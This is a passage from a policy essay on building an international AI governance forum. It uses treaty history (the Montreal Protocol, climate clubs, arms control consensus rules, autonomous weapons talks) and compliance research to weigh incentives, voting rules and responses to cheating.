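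Trade threats and extra time were not enough to bring in most developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, and India and China made clear that they would need money. At a meeting in London that year, members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of complying. It received $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then rose quickly, and each new member raised the cost of staying out, because non-members had fewer countries to trade with. The OECD says that the effects of the money and the trade bans cannot be separated. Its account suggests that the fund brought in India and China, and that the bans then gave nearly everyone else a reason to follow.

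The extra time had drawbacks. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, fell by 88 percent in the European Union but rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India. African governments later complained that imports of used refrigerators were keeping their countries dependent on obsolete technology. These drawbacks were tolerable because developing countries had started from a low level of consumption. Giving a ten-year delay to AI developers that are only months behind the leaders would be much more dangerous.

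The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators may lack. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives, and many companies later replaced CFCs more cheaply than they had expected. A country that gave up CFCs didn't lose a military or economic lead. The case shows that penalties and payments can bring in reluctant states when compliance is affordable, but it doesn't show that they would work on a state that believes its security depends on the restricted activity.

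### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tried to estimate how large a penalty for staying out would have to be to get countries to join. A club is an agreement that admits only those who meet a condition and keeps its benefits from outsiders. Each member of his climate club would charge companies at least an agreed price per ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

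He divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each would maximize its own income, net of climate damage. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price ($12.50, $25, $50 or $100 a ton) and tariff (0 to 10 percent). For each one, he searched by computer for a group of members that no set of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions taking part, out of 15 |
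|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group |

Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, without letting them impose penalties, and every run ended with no members.

Suppose the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff on outsiders, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off by joining than by staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off by joining. The change comes from the $15.6 billion that the club's tariffs would cost it as an outsider and the $36.7 billion that it would gain as a member by taxing imports from the countries still outside. The members therefore have a reason to impose the penalty,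 unlike a group that punishes a cheat by giving up its own restraint.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the price rises, while the tariff costs an outsider the same amount. A penalty strong enough to support modest rules may therefore be too weak to support strict ones. A government might accept AI testing to keep its access to a market but still refuse a limit on development.

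The results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. A tariff on all goods would conflict with existing treaties, so Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But many of the governments that the tariffs are meant to pressure would have to consent to the change. He also warns of the danger to the world trading system and presents the club as an illustration, not a specific proposal.

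Retaliation is most likely when the outsider is strong. In his simulations, the United States joined in 70 percent of the combinations with a tariff and China in 63 percent, but those figures might be much lower if either could retaliate with its own tariffs. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the largest users of the chemicals were members from the start.

Nordhaus also leaves out payments between members, which were essential to the Montreal Protocol. In his example, three countries share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them could propose a new division that gives them 110 each and the third 80, and whatever the division, two countries can always propose a similar change. The Montreal fund may have avoided this problem because it paid only the agreed extra costs of compliance and most rich members contributed according to the UN's existing scale. An AI forum that offers payments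 would do well to set a similar formula in advance.

### Rewards and penalties in AI

A forum could use advanced chips, cloud computing, access to markets or shared safety research to influence an actor.

| What the members control | Whom it influences most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | States and companies that can't make their own | Smuggling, retaliation and growing domestic production |
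| Cloud computing | Developers that rent their computing power | No effect on developers with their own data centres |
| Access to markets | Companies that earn money abroad | Little effect on models that people can download for free |
| Shared safety research | Actors that want safer models but lack expertise | Withholding it may make an outsider more dangerous |

Chips probably give the most influence, because so few companies can make them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in April 2025 it also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier rules, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. It then loosened the controls, letting Nvidia resume H20 sales that summer. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese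 customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

By September 2026, the American-led Pax Silica initiative was trying to build AI supply chains among allies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar coalition of democracies, according to *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), an article from Australia's Lowy Institute that Huxiu published in Chinese. The article objects that nobody has agreed which countries count as democracies, and gives Turkey and India as doubtful cases.

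These policies were meant to slow a rival, raise revenue or strengthen alliances, and none offered China more chips in return for accepting safety rules. A penalty that continues whatever the target does gives it no reason to comply. To use chips as the Montreal members used CFCs, the United States would have to say which commitments and inspections would qualify a buyer for access, and other governments would have to believe that it would keep the offer open. The United States might be unwilling to make such an offer, since chips sold to a member that later cheats are hard to recover.

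The controls have some effect on Chinese developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, though Anthropic supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek. But China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which electric car makers need. Nordhaus's assumption of no retaliation would be wrong here.

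The essay in The Cairo Review argues that the controls prevent any worldwide safety framework, because none can work without China. That goes too far, since China attended the Bletchley summit a year after the first controls. More plausibly, the controls make China suspicious of proposals to limit computing power, which is where their effect would matter most.

Access to cloud computing is easier to withdraw than chips, because a provider can close an account. Controlling that access gives the most influence over developers that rent their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, and very little over Google, which owns its data centres. The largest providers are American, so other governments would need the US government's help or the providers' cooperation. Using cloud access to pressure a state is harder. The Cairo Review's essay argues that military-linked Chinese companies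 would never put sensitive work on foreign servers. If so, cutting them off would not affect the projects that worry other governments most.

More governments can use access to their markets as leverage. The Lowy Institute article recommends writing AI rules into trade agreements, so that a country that breaks them loses trade benefits. It cites the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which already covers cooperation on AI and has binding terms on data, and one that the Southeast Asian group ASEAN is preparing. Individual governments can also act against a company. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok after people used it to make deepfakes, and restored access after its owners promised safeguards. That demand covered only one product, and a company might rather lose a small market than accept limits on its most profitable work.

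A trade penalty on goods made with AI would be harder to apply. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether an engineer designed it with help from a noncompliant model. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar ban for this reason. An AI forum would do better to restrict the models themselves and the companies that sell them.

Safety research is the easiest reward to offer, since sharing it doesn't use it up. Withholding it is a poor penalty, because members also suffer if an outsider builds a dangerous model for lack of a good test. The research may also have little value to a strong developer that can do its own. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China presented its own network of AI safety organisations, which was already working on how to test models, so an exchange could benefit both sides. A forum could share basic safety methods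 with everyone and reserve early test results, which reveal more about members' models, for actors that contribute their own.

The United States poses the largest difficulty. It controls much of the chip supply and most of the large cloud companies, so a forum that includes it can put pressure on almost anyone else. If the United States stays out, the others lose most of this leverage. They could still restrict access to their markets, and the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could withhold equipment or chips that American companies need. But all three depend on American technology or protection, and they would be risking that for an agreement that its strongest potential member had already refused to join.

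## Choosing decision rules that one member cannot use to block

An actor that has met a forum's terms of entry can still block any agreement if the forum decides by consensus. Under consensus, unlike in a unanimous vote, the chair asks whether anyone objects to a proposal, and it passes if nobody does. A member that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent, or stop it with one objection and no explanation.

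Consensus rules are common in arms control. In 1978, the UN General Assembly told the body that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus, while the Assembly's own disarmament committee, the First Committee, can vote, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Military powers often insist on consensus as a condition of taking part because they don't want a majority of smaller states to write rules for their weapons.

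Some forums have a voting rule but don't use it. At review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may decide by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour pause to look for consensus, but they have never done so. In 2022, Russia alone blocked the conference's final document.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, who was studying fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, described the "law of the least ambitious programme". If a rule needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties consider it only on its own merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. A rule can go further if reluctant parties are offered something in return. The Montreal Protocol's fund, for example, gave India and China a reason to accept limits that they would have refused on their merits.

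The earlier pollution example with eleven states shows how much the voting rule can matter. Suppose that without an agreement every state pollutes at level 12. State one wants a limit of 1 for everybody, state two wants 2, and so on up to state eleven. A state accepts any limit that is at least as close to its own preference as 12 is. Under consensus, the strictest limit that can pass is 10, since state eleven would reject anything lower. If eight votes are enough, a limit of 4 can pass.

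States nine, ten and eleven would vote against the limit of 4 and could then refuse to join, because a vote on a treaty's text doesn't oblige any state to sign it. Suppose all three keep polluting as before. The table compares the two outcomes for two possible values of state eleven's share of the pollution, with the other ten states producing equal shares of the rest.

| State eleven's share of all pollution | Total cut if all eleven accept a limit of 10 | Total cut if eight accept a limit of 4 and three stay out |
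|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 17 percent | 48 percent |
| 72 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |

Outvoting a state with 10 percent of the activity nearly triples the cut, but outvoting one with 72 percent achieves slightly less than the weak text would have. These shares match Epoch AI's figures for China and the United States in the computing power added since 2022.

Consensus can produce strong texts. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus and finished it in 1992. The treaty bans a whole class of weapons, sets deadlines for destroying them and lets inspectors into chemical plants. The United States and Russia both wanted it by then. The law therefore predicts a weak text only if a significant party wants one.

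### Signs that a text has lost its content

Downs and colleagues warned that high compliance may show only that an agreement requires little. The number of states that sign an agreement or comply with it is therefore poor evidence of its value. A convener learns more by working out what each member would have to do differently after signing.

| Feature of the text | Why it suggests hollowing out | When it may be harmless |
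|---|---|---|
| "Should" in place of "shall" | A member that ignores a recommendation breaks no duty | Members have agreed to write binding rules next |
| Exemptions for the main actors | The rule binds only those who did little of the activity | The exemption is short and the actor does little of the activity |
| No inspection | Nobody can tell who is complying | Others can observe the conduct from outside |
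| No date | A member can always claim that it is still preparing | Another body has the power to set dates |

A weak text may also be what most members wanted from the start, so a convener can compare successive drafts to find out whether concessions weakened it. For example, members may have dropped a deadline after one of them objected, yet still failed to get that member's signature.

A weak first text can also lead to a strong second one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked states only to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on the stronger Montreal Protocol. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes states' commitments in AI forums as soft law, which has no legal force. Most of these texts, including the AI summit declarations, would therefore show several of the signs in the table, and their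 value depends heavily on what follows them.

### The nuclear test ban

In August 1996, at the Conference on Disarmament, India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. It objected that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

The vote got round India's veto over the text, but the treaty still lets India or any of 43 other named states block it, because it takes effect only when all 44 have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia had wanted India, Pakistan and Israel bound from the start. India had also objected to the ratification clause, which put pressure on it to join a treaty it opposed.

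Nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing in 2025. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Each of these nine states can point to the others, so none has to defend blocking the treaty alone.

The treaty has still had some effect. Its organisation built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's tests. No other state openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1998 and the end of 2025. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty comes into force, so members can't settle a dispute about a very small explosion.

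The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the restricted chemicals, without naming them. A threshold like this ensures that a treaty covers enough of the activity, but it can still give a large state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 percent of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36 percent, refused, so the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which ratified only after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. If the United States' share of all AI computing power matches its share of recent additions, about 72 percent, a treaty on computing power with any threshold above about 28 percent couldn't take effect without the country.

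### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United States supported talks on a treaty to regulate arms exports only if they ran by consensus. On 28 March 2013, the last day of the final conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including Russia, China and India. The treaty took effect on 24 December 2014, as the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) records.

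The three objectors delayed the treaty by less than a week. The consensus rule had a more lasting effect through the concessions that negotiators had already made. The United States had opposed covering ammunition, for instance, so the treaty imposes fewer duties on ammunition than on weapons. The General Assembly voted on the text with these concessions included. The other states had weakened the treaty to include the United States, which accounts for about two-fifths of the world's exports of major weapons. The country signed in 2013 but never ratified, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

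Some states that had not voted for the treaty joined later, including China in 2020. According to Common Dreams (2015), the members agreed at their first conference, in Mexico in 2015, to decide by majority vote instead of consensus, partly to prevent powerful states from vetoing decisions.

The treaty leaves each government to judge whether its own exports carry too great a risk of serious abuses, and nobody checks those judgements. European members kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, some after pausing sales. A majority vote can get a blocked text adopted, but it doesn't restore duties that negotiators had already left out to avoid a veto.

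### The landmine ban

In May 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, agreed by consensus on new limits on landmines. Armies could still use mines that soldiers marked and fenced, or that disabled themselves. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

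Governments had to endorse a declaration supporting a ban on anti-personnel mines before they could join the negotiations. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exemption for Korea, another for mines that protect anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw during a war. The others refused, and the United States didn't sign. The treaty took effect in 1999 with no exemptions. Members had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

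The Mine Ban Treaty has more than 160 member states, which have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. It also influenced some non-members. The United States stayed out but almost stopped using these mines after 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined either.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. They thought that keeping to a ban Russia had not accepted might put them at a disadvantage in a war. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. Members could also leave an AI agreement if a rival outside it gained a military advantage.

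Russia joined the weaker CCW protocol of 1996 and still used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Waiting for it to agree to a ban would have left the five states with about 27 fewer years of an almost worldwide ban, and with a text that didn't restrain Russia. Their withdrawals therefore don't show that the organisers should have kept the talks inside the CCW.

### The plastics treaty

In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if negotiators couldn't reach consensus. At the Paris session in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others objected to that rule. The dispute took up much of the first two days and ended with a statement that members disagreed about the rule. Since then, anyone who wanted a vote would first have had to establish that voting was allowed.

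About a hundred countries wanted a plastics treaty that limited production. Oil and plastics producers, later joined by the United States, wanted one mainly about waste. In Geneva in August 2025, the chair offered a draft with no limits on production. Many governments rejected it as worthless, and the session ended without an agreed text. In February 2026, governments met for one day to choose a new chair.

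The countries that wanted limits preferred no treaty to a weak one. Their refusal kept the subject open, but plastic production continued to grow without new limits, which suits the producers. These countries could still do what Canada did for landmines and create a strict treaty among willing states. This might work better for plastics than it did for landmines, because members could refuse to import plastic products from outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with refrigerators. However, some of the largest producers would be outside from the start.

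### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), now 128 in number, have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014, the longest test of consensus in any AI-related talks. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

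A group of government experts did most of the work, but in 2021 it failed to agree on a substantive report. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of this failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The Belgian chair published the text as his own summary, which committed nobody. In a dispute about incendiary weapons the same year, Ireland complained that consensus gave a few states a veto, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, described the CCW's practice as giving every delegation an absolute veto.

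Members can use that veto long before anyone proposes a treaty. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2023 they couldn't confirm the rules of procedure for their annual meeting and settled the experts' next mandate behind closed doors. In 2024 Russia would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers, so the members met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, by Reaching Critical Will's count. Russia blocked the agenda again on the first day of the review conference in November 2026.

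In 2023 the members asked the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. According to a UN transcript, the chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty held votes in the General Assembly's First Committee. In November 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and five voted against. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted to ask the CCW to move to negotiations, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, so its position was not fixed. Few governments opposed negotiations, but the 2026 resolution returned the decision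 to the CCW, where the United States and Russia could each block it.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

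They gave different reasons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and cited its own earlier paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed over the week.

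| Stage | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both in dispute | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
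| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 version because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was also said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the treaty's supporters gained nothing by giving up the word "protocol", because he could not accept "negotiate" whatever the resulting document was called. They might have learned this earlier by asking Russia which words it had authority to accept before changing the text.

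The supporters also had little bargaining power. The experts' mandate had run out, so without a decision the talks would have stopped without producing any rules. Only the states that want rules lose anything when a consensus forum fails, so the majority made most of the concessions.

Opinions of the outcome differ. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a significant step forward and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but admitted that it could be seen as falling short. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the failure to launch negotiations and renewed its call for binding rules.

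The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just its elements, in 2027 and 2028. But it omits almost all the commitments in Schialer's draft. It sets a date for finishing a text but none for binding rules. The members will decide on the legal form after they have drafted the text, and any one of them can then insist on a voluntary instrument.

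Supporters could try to change the voting rule. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, proposes that the CCW keep consensus as an aim but allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose a different voting procedure. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST. If nearly all of them are CCW members and would vote that way, the proposal could pass. But several that are only "open" to a treaty might not want to outvote the United States and Russia, and those two countries could leave or ignore a forum that also oversees the existing protocols.

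The other option is to leave the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed separate talks with majority voting on procedure and substance, a firm deadline and wide participation. Such talks would probably produce a stronger text, but without the United States, Russia and perhaps other producers of these weapons. The landmine treaty had influence in similar conditions, partly because armies could manage without anti-personnel mines. An army that gave up weapons that react faster than human operators might be at a much greater disadvantage, so a treaty without the main producers would be less likely than the landmine treaty to change their conduct and more likely to lose members that feel threatened. It might still settle definitions, and it would bind the states that joined to keep their own weapons under human control.

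### What each alternative costs

| Rule | Where states have used it | Cost when the outvoted member is powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | UN General Assembly | The member ignores the result, which usually isn't binding |
| Two-thirds or another supermajority | Landmine talks in Oslo | The member refuses to sign, or leaves |
| Opt-out | International Whaling Commission | The member stays but exempts itself from the rule |
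| Consensus minus one | European security conference, 1992 | One ally is enough to restore the veto |
| Moving to another forum | Arms Trade Treaty, landmine ban | The new text may not cover most of the activity |

A simple majority is the easiest rule to use, but also the one a great power can most easily dismiss. It works for decisions that don't need the outvoted member's cooperation, such as the appointment of the UN's AI panel, which went ahead although the United States voted against it. It also suits procedural decisions. If the CCW's members could have decided on agendas and observers by majority vote, Russia could still have blocked a treaty but could not have disrupted the meetings.

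A supermajority gives the losing side more protection, and conveners can also require that it include a majority of each main group. The Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds vote to tighten the phase-out of chemicals it already covers, provided the vote includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the rich ones. The change then binds all members, including those who voted against it. Northern Ireland's sufficient consensus rule worked on a similar principle. In an AI forum, the groups might be states with frontier developers and states without them. But if the first group has only two or three states, requiring a majority of it could give one or two of them a veto.

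Opt-outs let a strict rule pass while exempting only the members that object. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway lodged a formal objection, which exempted it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, while most other members stopped. An opt-out is tolerable if the objector's conduct only adds to a total, such as the number of whales caught, but not under a ban on publishing dangerous model weights, where one release can make them available to everyone. Opt-outs also show publicly which members have not accepted the rule, which a vague consensus text hides.

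In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted a "consensus minus one" rule, which let it act against a member without that member's consent in cases of gross violations of its commitments. It used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia that year. The rule was little help against Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because Belarus could object on Russia's behalf. It would not have changed the outcome on autonomous weapons either, because both the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Consensus minus one therefore protects a forum only from a member that objects alone, which great powers seldom do. Chairs sometimes overrule a lone objector without a formal rule. At the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared a text adopted over Bolivia's objection, but she could hardly have done so if the United States had objected.

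Moving to another forum works best as a prepared threat. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty could go to the General Assembly within days because they had a finished text and the votes. Canada gave governments a reason to decide by setting a date for signing a landmine ban. Changing forums after years of concessions is less useful, unless supporters return to an earlier, stronger draft.

A convener does best to settle the decision rule before there is a draft to fight over, as the Paris dispute over voting in the plastics treaty talks showed. The rule might be that members seek consensus until a fixed date and then vote. A reluctant member would then have to compare the draft with what the others would adopt without its support, rather than with no agreement. This puts pressure on the member only if it would lose something by staying out, so the vote needs to come with a penalty or reward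 like those that brought outsiders into the Montreal Protocol.

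## Dealing with members who join and then cheat

Some members may break a rule after the forum adopts it. How much this should worry a convener depends partly on whether membership changes how governments behave. If it does, a forum could admit an unreliable government and expect it to improve. Researchers disagree about how often membership has this effect.

### Whether treaties change their members

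Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the staff or money to carry out their promises, and the time that large changes take. For instance, four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help.

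If most breaches are like this, clearer rules and practical help will do more than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit does when many drivers go slightly over it. They treat general compliance by states as a useful working assumption, and admit that nobody can prove it. Downs and colleagues warned that high compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little.

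In *Social States*, Johnston looked for changes in Chinese diplomats who took part in four security forums between 1980 and 2000: the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban talks, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the ASEAN Regional Forum, which discusses security in Asia. Newcomers to a forum may copy how others behave, seek their approval, or come to share their beliefs. The most striking case is the test ban, which China signed in 1996 even though it would preserve an American advantage. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. Johnston attributes China's decision to sign largely to concern for its image.

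The study is good evidence that a seat can influence a government that is hard to pressure in other ways. But diplomats don't control the armed forces, and China has not ratified the test ban, although it has not openly tested a weapon since signing.

Human rights treaties are a harder test, because governments rarely punish one another for breaking them. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. But after controlling for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, Hathaway found that ratifying was not reliably associated with better conduct for any treaty, and was associated with worse conduct for several. Fully democratic countries were an exception.

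Hathaway suggests that ratifying a treaty can relieve the pressure on a government to change, because other governments reward it for ratifying and seldom check whether it complies. She also cautions that abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may simply learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, examined governments that were already repressive when they ratified the main treaties on civil rights and torture. Repressive governments ratified as often as others did. The most violent had about a 50 percent chance of improving, whether or not they had ratified. Their chances were not clearly better 15 years later, which counts against the idea that they only needed more time.

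Activists can still make use of a promise that a government does not intend to keep. In an earlier article, *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that links to international campaign groups improved governments' conduct even where ratification alone did not. Simmons is more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, concluding that ratification improves conduct on average because people inside the country use the treaty to make demands. This kind of pressure may help AI agreements less, because few people outside a company know what it is training, whereas prisoners and their families know about torture.

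### Constraining members or screening them

Because states choose which treaties to join, these comparisons have the same selection problem as the studies of peace agreements. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein asked whether treaties constrain their members or only attract states that would have complied anyway.

She tested this on Article VIII, under which members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and similar transactions. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, and the others in 76 percent.

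Much of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before signing. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions.

The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier adjusted for measurable conditions, such as economic growth and trade shocks, and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also allowed for factors that are hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She used one equation to predict which countries would sign and two others to predict which signatories and non-signatories would restrict payments. Countries that were more likely to sign than predicted were also less likely to restrict payments than predicted, which suggests that some unmeasured quality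 explained both. After she adjusted for it, signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, which nobody can check directly. Her precise estimates are therefore doubtful, but the fall in restrictions before signing is visible in the raw data.

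Screening helps a forum that can choose its members, but a forum that needs to bind a particular difficult actor can't rely on it, since a strict test might keep that actor out. The research also gives little reason to expect that membership alone will reform such an actor. The case for admitting it then depends more on whether the other members can detect cheating and what they can take away in response.

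### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but North Korea delayed its inspection agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

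Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. American satellite photographs also pointed to two undeclared nuclear waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In an article published that spring, Chayes and Chayes had cited North Korea as a country that pressure had persuaded to accept inspections.

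North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States then negotiated with it directly. North Korea shut down its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the shutdown.

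The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

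Outsiders learned a lot from North Korea's membership. Within months of entering the country, inspectors had physical evidence that its declaration was false, and a country outside the treaty would probably not have let them in. The 1994 deal also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, under watch for eight years. The United States negotiated that deal outside the treaty but relied on the treaty's inspectors to check it.

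The treaty's weaknesses helped North Korea too. The country was a member for more than six years before inspections began, and when it left it kept the material and equipment it had acquired as a member. The UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until 2006. American pressure had ended suspicious programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, but both depended on the United States for their defence, so they had much more to lose than North Korea did.

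### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country by ship in June 2014.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. Its forces continued to use chlorine, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, held the government responsible. Their evidence included traces in the sarin that matched an ingredient from the stockpile Syria had handed over after joining the treaty.

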